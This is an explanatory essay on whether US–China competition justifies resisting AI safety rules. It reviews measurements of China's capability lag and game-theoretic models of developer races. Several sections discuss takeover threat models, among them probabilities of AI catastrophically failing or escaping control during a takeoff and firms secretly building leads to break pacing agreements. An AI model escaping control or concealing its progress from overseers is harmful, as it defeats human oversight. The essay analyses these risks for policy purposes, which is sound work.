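# US–China AI competition and safety regulation: what a standards body would change

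## The race argument and what it assumes

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and politicians in both countries describe the field as a contest between them. Over the past few years, governments, researchers and some developers have proposed rules to make AI safer, such as tests a model must pass before the public can use it. Anyone who proposes such a rule in Washington can expect to hear that it would slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on.

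The race argument rests on two separate claims. The first is that fear of China makes American officials and developers less willing to accept safety rules. The second is that standards and testing requirements slow the development of frontier models (general AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time) enough for Chinese developers to gain ground. Either claim can be true without the other. Officials might reject a rule that would have delayed American companies by a week, and they might accept one that caused a long delay if China seemed far behind.

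The main American developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) singles out Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen) among their Chinese rivals. The Chinese companies mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the leading American companies mostly keep their parameters secret and sell access to their models.

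The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and best practice, and President Trump's AI Action Plan also tasked it with evaluating Chinese frontier models. In China, a national standards committee called TC260 drafts technical standards for cybersecurity, including some for generative AI.

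### What a rule can delay

A developer first trains a model, which can take months on a large cluster of chips. Its staff then use the model internally, including to write code and run experiments for the next one, before the developer releases it to the public. A rule can delay any of these steps, and how much the delay sets the developer back depends heavily on the step.

Suppose a government review adds two months before each public release. Every release then comes two months later than it would have, but the delay doesn't grow with each new model, because training and internal use continue during the review. If a rule instead makes all training a tenth slower, the delay grows over time, reaching two months after twenty months and four after forty. Delaying internal use has an effect somewhere between these two, because the company has to wait for a tool it uses to build the next model.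 A long enough hold on release will eventually slow training too, because sales pay for chips.

Whom a rule binds matters as much as what it delays. A market-access rule might bar companies from selling an AI model in the United States until it has passed a test for help with biological weapons. DeepSeek would have to pass the same test as OpenAI. A development rule might forbid any training run above a certain size without a licence. It would bind only developers within American jurisdiction, so Moonshot, in Beijing, could ignore it. A market-access rule gives a foreign rival no advantage in the market it covers, though an American company may still lose sales elsewhere if it holds back its release worldwide. Open weights make a market-access rule harder to enforce, because officials can reach a company that sells a service far more easily than a person who downloads a file.

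### The argument in its strongest form

On 27 January 2025, as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was driving down American stock prices, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defended the president's decision to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. He wrote in a post that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri quotes the post in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues at length against this reasoning.

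The post's argument is stronger than its tone suggests. More capable AI improves cyber operations, intelligence and military planning. It may also speed up AI research, which could make a small lead grow. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Sacks, protesting against delays to American releases in June 2026, put the American lead at only six to nine months. A rule that binds only American developers therefore shortens an already small lead, and China has promised nothing in return. Losing the lead may also be permanent, whereas Congress can add a missing safety rule next year.

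Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than is technically possible. But he accepted that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with this passage.

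Trump's version of the race argument is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). When reporters asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and warned that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, collects both statements from Reuters and Axios reports.

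All this is good evidence that officials cite China as their reason for resisting rules, but weaker evidence that China is their actual reason. Trump also said that the dangers would not come about, and a president who believes that has little reason to want safety rules, even without a rival. Companies have their own interest in resisting rules. OpenAI told the federal government in March 2025 that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked it to override those that affect frontier models. The argument was available to technology firms well before frontier models existed. Abiri cites the notes that Mark Zuckerberg brought to a Senate hearing in 2018, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

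### Abiri's objection

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether dropping safety rules would achieve the policy's goal of national security, which he does not dispute. He argues that the policy makes sense only if three things are all true: a brief period of faster, unregulated development produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

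He challenges the idea of a lasting lead with figures from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. China narrowed these gaps with about a tenth of America's AI computing capacity and $9.3 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with America's $109 billion.

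Abiri's explanation is diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods and results to its followers. Developers publish papers and open models, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change employers. Costs also fall so fast that a follower can repeat last year's achievement cheaply. The price of running a model of a given quality dropped 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. DeepSeek spent about $6 million on the training run that matched an OpenAI model, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, although Abiri grants that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. In his view, chip export controls have mostly led Chinese engineers to economise.

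The trouble lies in what those percentages measure. A Chatbot Arena rating has no natural zero, so 1.7% of it is not 1.7% of anything in particular. Exams such as MMLU have a ceiling, and once the leader nears full marks the follower closes the gap simply by continuing to improve. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a comparison on easy and hard tests at the same moment:

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 (China) | GPT-5.5 (US) | Claude Mythos Preview (US) |
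|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025, school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench, rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench, building attacks on a browser engine | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The Chinese model scores almost as high as the American ones on the mathematics test, but only about half as high or less on the last two tests. Someone could use this table to report either a vanishing gap or a wide one.

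Abiri's figures also stop in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how many months after American models Chinese models reach a given level. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen, and every model at the frontier has been American. So the lag in months has not closed, even though the gap in test scores has collapsed. American developers do not keep any one capability to themselves for long, and Abiri is right that a sprint will not lock in a permanent advantage. But they have repeatedly renewed a lead of some months for three years. Sacks's argument needs only a lead of that size, and he can use Abiri's own finding to support it, because a rule that delays American developers by months could use up a lead that is only months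 long.

The evidence that rules add little delay is weaker. IBM more than halved the time it needs to clear data for use in AI after it adopted shared standards for recording where data comes from, but this was a change to its own internal procedures. A British scheme that lets financial firms try out products under a regulator's supervision shortened authorisation by 40% compared with the same regulator's ordinary process, not with having no process. Abiri cites, as early evidence about AI regulation, a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. Those investors were talking about the market in digital assets. He also concedes that bad rules cause drag, citing the Dodd–Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, which raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. None of these examples shows how many weeks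 a safety test would add to the development of a frontier model.

The remaining claim is that being first makes a country safer. Abiri answers that rivals will have the same dangerous capabilities within months, while the harm from releasing them without safeguards will last. That harm begins with cyberattacks and disinformation, then extends to help with biological weapons and eventually to systems that nobody controls. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could provoke a war, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and each side may believe that the balance of power is shifting against it. They also point out that the United States might lose the race.

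Abiri's most important concession is that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority allowed a country to secure its critical infrastructure or achieve a decisive breakthrough in defence. Much of the disagreement is about whether a short lead could be decisive. People who expect AI to improve at roughly its present pace can treat a seven-month lead as a temporary commercial advantage. Those who expect AI systems to start improving themselves rapidly think that whoever is seven months ahead when that begins may stay ahead permanently.

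### How large the lead is

A lag stated in months is less exact than it sounds because it depends on which models an analyst compares. If a Chinese model released in June beats an American model from January but falls short of one from March, it is between three and five months behind. The analyst can report either number, or use a trend line to estimate one in between.

CAISI draws trend lines using a single ability score for each model, which it estimates from the model's results on many tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI downloads the Chinese models' weights and runs them on its own servers. It measures the American models' capabilities with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals do not lower their scores. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model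 but still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, and similar in cyber capabilities to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. Z.ai had claimed that the model's capability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI had built, and that had not leaked into training data, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6. CAISI is not neutral, since its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI, but its estimates are well within the range that Epoch finds.

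A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the mood in Washington changed abruptly. Officials had been reassured by estimates that America led by six to twelve months, but Axios now ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 counts that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. The Korea Times reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released newer models.

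Government testers had been less impressed with K3. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined the model on cyber tasks only. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The two institutes call these results preliminary and do not convert them into a gap in months between K3 and the American models. The results are also weak evidence of K3's ability in other fields, such as chemistry.

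Measurements from the autumn disagree on whether Chinese models are catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that they trailed by 3% on LiveBench, another collection of tests, down from 9% in May. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could reach nine because of tighter American limits on renting chips in Asia and better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. A gap of six months, give or take three, is a reasonable summary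 of the broad measures.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the comparison gave three months. The comparison sorts models by how they are released, not by country, so it does not measure America's lead over China, even though the strongest open models of 2026 have been Chinese. If Meta published the weights of a stronger model, the open–closed lag would shrink without any gain for China. The four-month average also covers a shorter period than the seven-month average for the US–China gap, which runs from 2023. For a security official, the open–closed lag is the time until anybody, including a criminal group, can run a model with a given capability on their own machines.

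All of these comparisons rely on models that developers have released or handed over for testing, so they miss any that a company is using only in-house. If a government review delayed an American model's release by two months, the published gap would shrink by up to two months, even though the company's engineers would still be working with the model.

### Whether China is running the same race

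The race argument also assumes that China has the same goal as the United States. American advocates of racing increasingly mean a race to artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, or to the superintelligence that might follow it. In 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn that an American sprint could change that.

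Chinese leaders do talk about competition. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. At another Politburo session, in April 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master high-end chips, but the official summary emphasized self-reliance and applications. A government can want the best factories, the best surveillance and its own supply of chips without trying to build a machine that surpasses human beings. Abiri also notes that Beijing makes these decisions in private, so outside scholars have to infer its intentions from speeches and successive drafts of rules.

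The public statements do not settle much. In September China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's call to preserve the democratic lead by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the experts whom Chen interviewed called the winner-takes-all view narrow. But those experts were speaking to a state newspaper, and China would benefit if Washington relaxed its chip controls. One of them added that the United States would not constrain China's progress. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) found no sign in July that Beijing would slow down in step with Washington. It describes a country that was promoting open models and founding its own international AI organisation, while still reviewing its own models before release.

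China's ambitions may matter less to the race argument than they seem to. Even if China wanted only better factory software, it would still learn from whatever US developers publish, and could have very capable models a few months after them without having planned to. Its ambitions matter more for what would happen if the United States slowed down. China would use the chance to overtake if it were set on building superintelligence, but the slowdown might make little difference to it if it were mainly building applications.

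Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, thinks American anxiety no longer has any connection to the measurements. People in Washington told her that the country should widen its lead first and could then slow down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough. She thinks the anxiety comes from popular beliefs about Chinese advantages, such as talent, electricity and data, which she considers exaggerated or irrelevant. For instance, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and China's abundant electricity cannot make up for the advanced chips it lacks. Amodei's limit is at least a number, the size of the lead, which can be compared with the length of a delay. The people Qian met had no such figure, and even a two-year lead might not have satisfied them.

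## Models of competing developers under one rule

American developers compete with each other as well as with China, and the fear of being overtaken can discourage any of them from slowing down. For example, OpenAI may not want to hold back a model while Anthropic carries on. Congress could impose a limit on both companies at once, but it cannot do that to OpenAI and Moonshot. Several researchers have built mathematical models of competition between developers, which help to explain why a common rule, one that binds all competing developers, can achieve more than one company's decision to slow down.

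### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins by building the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

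The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with caution. If µ is 10, abandoning every precaution helps a team only as much as a skill increase of one-tenth of the full range. If µ is 0.1, a reckless team beats a careful one no matter how skilled the careful one is. The model also includes enmity, e, which is how much a team minds losing. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

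In an example with two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8, the chance that the AI works, so the extra percentage point gains the team 0.008. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which loses it 0.005. The cut leaves the team better off overall, and its rival has the same reason to make one. They stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

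Neither team got ahead by cutting safety, since each still won half the time. If a rule held both teams to complete safety, their odds of winning would not change and there would be no disaster. But if only one team adopted complete safety and its rival stayed at 0.5, the safer team's chance of winning would drop to one in eight. The probability of disaster would fall only to 44%, because the less careful team would usually win. A team could therefore want the rule and still refuse to adopt complete safety before its rival did.

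Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
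| Five teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, while a team that doesn't know its own capability chooses for the average case. When every team's capability is known to all, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the second team has no reason to undercut it. Its safety level then equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are the most dangerous. This lends some support to the people in Washington who told Qian that America should widen its lead before slowing down, although the model assumes that rivals cannot copy the leader.

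Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model, and extra teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, the probability of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, and the race ends immediately. Because the model doesn't represent time, it can explain why teams cut precautions but not how many months a rule would delay them.

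### Three companies and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between three companies, measured in months. All three go through a "takeoff period" at the same time. This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing capacity between research on more capable models, research on safety, and service to customers. A racing company puts 50% into capability research, 5% into safety research, and 45% into serving customers.

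Computing capacity doubles every six months regardless of what the companies decide. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace. But AI also speeds up the research, so the same amount of computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. At full speed, the takeoff takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in about the last three months.

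A company that halves its research share does not take twice as long. Gan gives the arrival date T, in months, for any research share x:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ is the full-speed research share of 0.5 and T₀ is the full-speed duration of 18 months. The exponent ε, set at one half, represents the diminishing returns. The growth rate γ makes a company's research capacity double every 12 months at a constant share. With these numbers the formula becomes:

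2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

For a research share of 25%, the square root is 1.41 and the right-hand side is 3.59, so T is 22.1 months. Halving the share delays arrival by only about four months, because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. This growth in chips offsets a smaller share much more over long periods. A company that devotes 0.06% of its computing to research arrives after 69 months. By then its total capacity has grown almost 3,000-fold, so that share is more computing than a racing company used for research at the start.

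The danger in the model is that AI fails catastrophically or escapes control. Part of it comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and builds up every month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties are still unknown. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore lets a company reach each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also means spending longer at each stage. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger.

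A catastrophe caused by any one of the three companies destroys them all. If there is none by the end, each company keeps its own business and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. A month's head start raises a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by about 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A company that arrives a year before both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three arrive together.

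Suppose the companies could wait one more month. Under a common rule they all wait, so no company's chance of winning the prize changes. They lose only a month's interest, which Gan sets at 0.25%, and the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least that much. A company that waits alone loses 2.75%, made up of the same interest and 2.5% from its worse odds of winning. It also slows only its own models, which cause a third of the industry's hazard. The value of a month must therefore be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for waiting alone to be worthwhile. Part of the problem is that the company's caution also protects its two rivals, and it gets nothing for that.

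This difference between 0.25% and 8.3% produces very different speeds:

| Who sets the speed | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
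| Four or five companies, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in this table maximises the companies' joint payoff. Gan does not count harm to anyone else, so the companies would choose this near-halt purely to protect their own businesses.

One company acting alone achieves much less than the common rule. If it cuts its research to 0.06% without a rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. By Gan's formula, the probability would fall to about 61% even if the rivals did not react, so most of the reduction comes from the restrained company's own models. That company arrives about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty. It would do better to speed up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary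 pledge on speed would not hold.

### Why the accord does not slow the race

Gan then applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies voluntarily committed to internal safety controls and outside audits. Under the accord, each company still decides how much computing to devote to capability research. A month's head start is worth as much as before, so a racing company still waits only if the value of a month reaches 8.3%. It keeps spending half its computing on research, and the takeoff still lasts 18 months.

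Audits might still lower the risk by making companies work harder on safety. Gan estimates the effect by requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing to safety, five times the original share. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on research would lower it further, to 4.1%, mostly because the rule cuts research to a small fraction of its racing level, which leaves far more time for safety knowledge to build up. Companies that are free to choose their speed also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit of the extra safety work. Similarly, if safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the companies accelerate and it falls only to 66%.

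Gan's conclusion about the accord follows almost directly from how the model represents it. The model treats the accord as a change in safety effort that does not affect the research decision, and it does not allow for audits to cause delays. In practice, an auditor might finish late, or a board committee might refuse to approve an AI model. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the monitoring and oversight would work. It therefore cannot show whether safety audits would delay American companies by a week or a year.

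The acceleration to 75% is also doubtful. A company that uses 25% of its computing for safety and 75% for research has none left for its customers. In the model the company loses nothing by this, because customer revenue during the takeoff does not count. In reality customers help pay for the chips, so a large safety requirement would probably take some computing away from research. Gan's argument that audits leave the reward for arriving first intact is more convincing. A standards body that set safety tests but did not limit speed would also leave that reward intact.

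### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. In a worked example, independent assessors estimate that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk, the chance would fall to about 40%. The AI Futures Project assumed three companies, offered the figures "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan also calls the numbers illustrative. The 75% in the results is therefore an assumption, and the 5.8% depends on it.

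The 40% figure affects the results because Gan uses it to calculate how much safety knowledge researchers gain in a month. Gan treats it as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, but the forecasters meant a cap on risk that allowed the United States to stay ahead of China. If safety research produced no knowledge, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. The claim that delay saves lives therefore depends on this estimated rate of learning, which no one has measured.

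A lower starting risk makes the common rule less valuable. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of only 5 to 10%, although the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an estimate that also covers futures without a takeoff. Below about 12%, Gan can no longer explain a 50% research share by competition for the prize, because the companies would fear catastrophe so little that impatience alone would make them go faster than that.

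Gan also did not measure how strongly the prize rewards speed, but chose the number that makes racing companies spend exactly half their computing on research. It is therefore unsurprising that competition for the prize explains much of their speed. This competition accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan first removes the prize's dependence on speed, but only 39% if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it causes. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% with the lower starting risk.

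The method breaks down when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Packing the same danger into fewer months makes each month more dangerous, so a company has more reason to get through the period quickly, and no strength of competition would lead it to choose a 50% research share. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months, so the method fails for part of that range. The case for a common rule still holds in a short takeoff, however. When Gan models a 9-month takeoff with the strength of competition unchanged, the companies put 95% of their computing into research and face a 77% chance of catastrophe, compared with 9.8% under a common rule.

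The most serious omission for the race argument is China. The common rule stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69, which would give Chinese developers 51 more months to close an American lead of about six months and move ahead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, since Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods. Gan's calculation for a rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months is therefore more relevant to Washington than the headline result. Such a rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, which is 28 of the 69 points that an unlimited rule would remove. This is a large reduction if the inputs are right, but the delay would use up the whole American lead.

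China also complicates the other remedy Gan considers, which is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. But Chinese companies could read the findings too, which Gan acknowledges but leaves out of the calculation. Gan discusses restraint between countries in a separate paper.

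### Companies that can respond to each other

Gan's companies choose a research share once and keep it until the end, so none of them can answer a rival's restraint with its own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, below that maximum. There is no danger as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it may become more likely the further ahead the leading firm gets.

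Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single monthly or yearly rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race because the extra profit from advancing together outweighs the danger. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two values, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.

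In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so both outcomes are possible. If the rival always races, the leader receives 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. If the rival would slow down in return once it had caught up, the leader would prefer to slow down, and the two could stay at the safety threshold permanently.

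This undermines Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Two companies that can see and respond to each other's moves may keep such a pledge if they consider the danger great enough. The pledge is harder to sustain when they can hide what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a version in which a firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys the model. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then holds only if the delay is short enough. Otherwise, a firm can secretly build a lead so large that it gains from breaking the agreement even if the rival later retaliates. American developers use their models internally before releasing them, so an agreement that relied on public releases would allow this kind of cheating.

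Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, because their teams move only once and a weak team that learns where it stands has more reason to gamble. A firm that moves repeatedly can use information to check that its rival is keeping its word. Even then, faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each is only moderately confident that the other is rational, better detection can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. But with very poor detection, both may race until disaster is certain.

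Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. For that to hold, the two governments would have to observe each other's internal progress at least as well as the firms in the model do, but developers in both countries keep much of their progress secret.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how many companies should be in the race. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed total is spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed and the risk rises. Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of companies, but in Gan's model each new company adds its own computing capacity. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that, above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose on average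 from reaching artificial general intelligence. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it might as well stay in and try to win.

According to UChicago Harris (2026), a public policy school where two of the second model's researchers work, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and slower development should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan's model offers less hope about what a single company can do. In its baseline, rivals barely react to a small act of restraint, and with a smaller prize they would speed up to take advantage of it. The disagreement is about how companies compete, and neither model has data to settle it. A company that paused and published how its rivals responded would provide better evidence than either model.

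Bueno de Mesquita also says that firms may support common constraints because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This could explain why a developer would ask for regulation while spending billions on moving faster. Competition can therefore make a company less willing to slow down alone but more willing to accept a rule that binds everyone. An American company has much less reason to welcome a limit on training that its Chinese competitors can ignore.

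## Models of a leading country that slows down alone

The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains how both estimates could be right. It extends Gan's model of the takeoff period from three companies to two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind.

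### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up and has less left to copy.

Suppose both countries advance by 1 unit a month, so a six-month lead is a gap of 6 units. The follower gets 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader stops, the follower halves the gap in 3.8 months. Diffusion then supplies only 0.4 units a month, and the follower's speed drops from 1 to 0.6. The final unit alone takes 3.8 months. Catching up takes 12 months in all, twice the original lead.

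Gan's general formula for the catch-up time T, in months, is:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the follower's own research speed, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the example, δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, so T is ln(5)/0.133, or 12.1 months.

Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculates how much of China's progress would have to come from diffusion for both to hold. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, that share is 81% at the start. The equations show why catching up can take longer than the lead, but the 81% is not a measurement and depends on the forecasters' judgement that catching up would take 12 months.

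For a follower that was keeping pace until the leader stopped, the simple formula gives these catch-up times:

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 months | 12.1 months | 16.1 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 8.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 20% | 4.5 months | 6.7 months | 8.9 months |
| None | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

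A smaller lead shortens the catch-up time in proportion. If the United States leads by four months, as CAISI estimated for the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, it could stop for at most eight months before China caught up, or only four if Chinese progress does not depend on American work.

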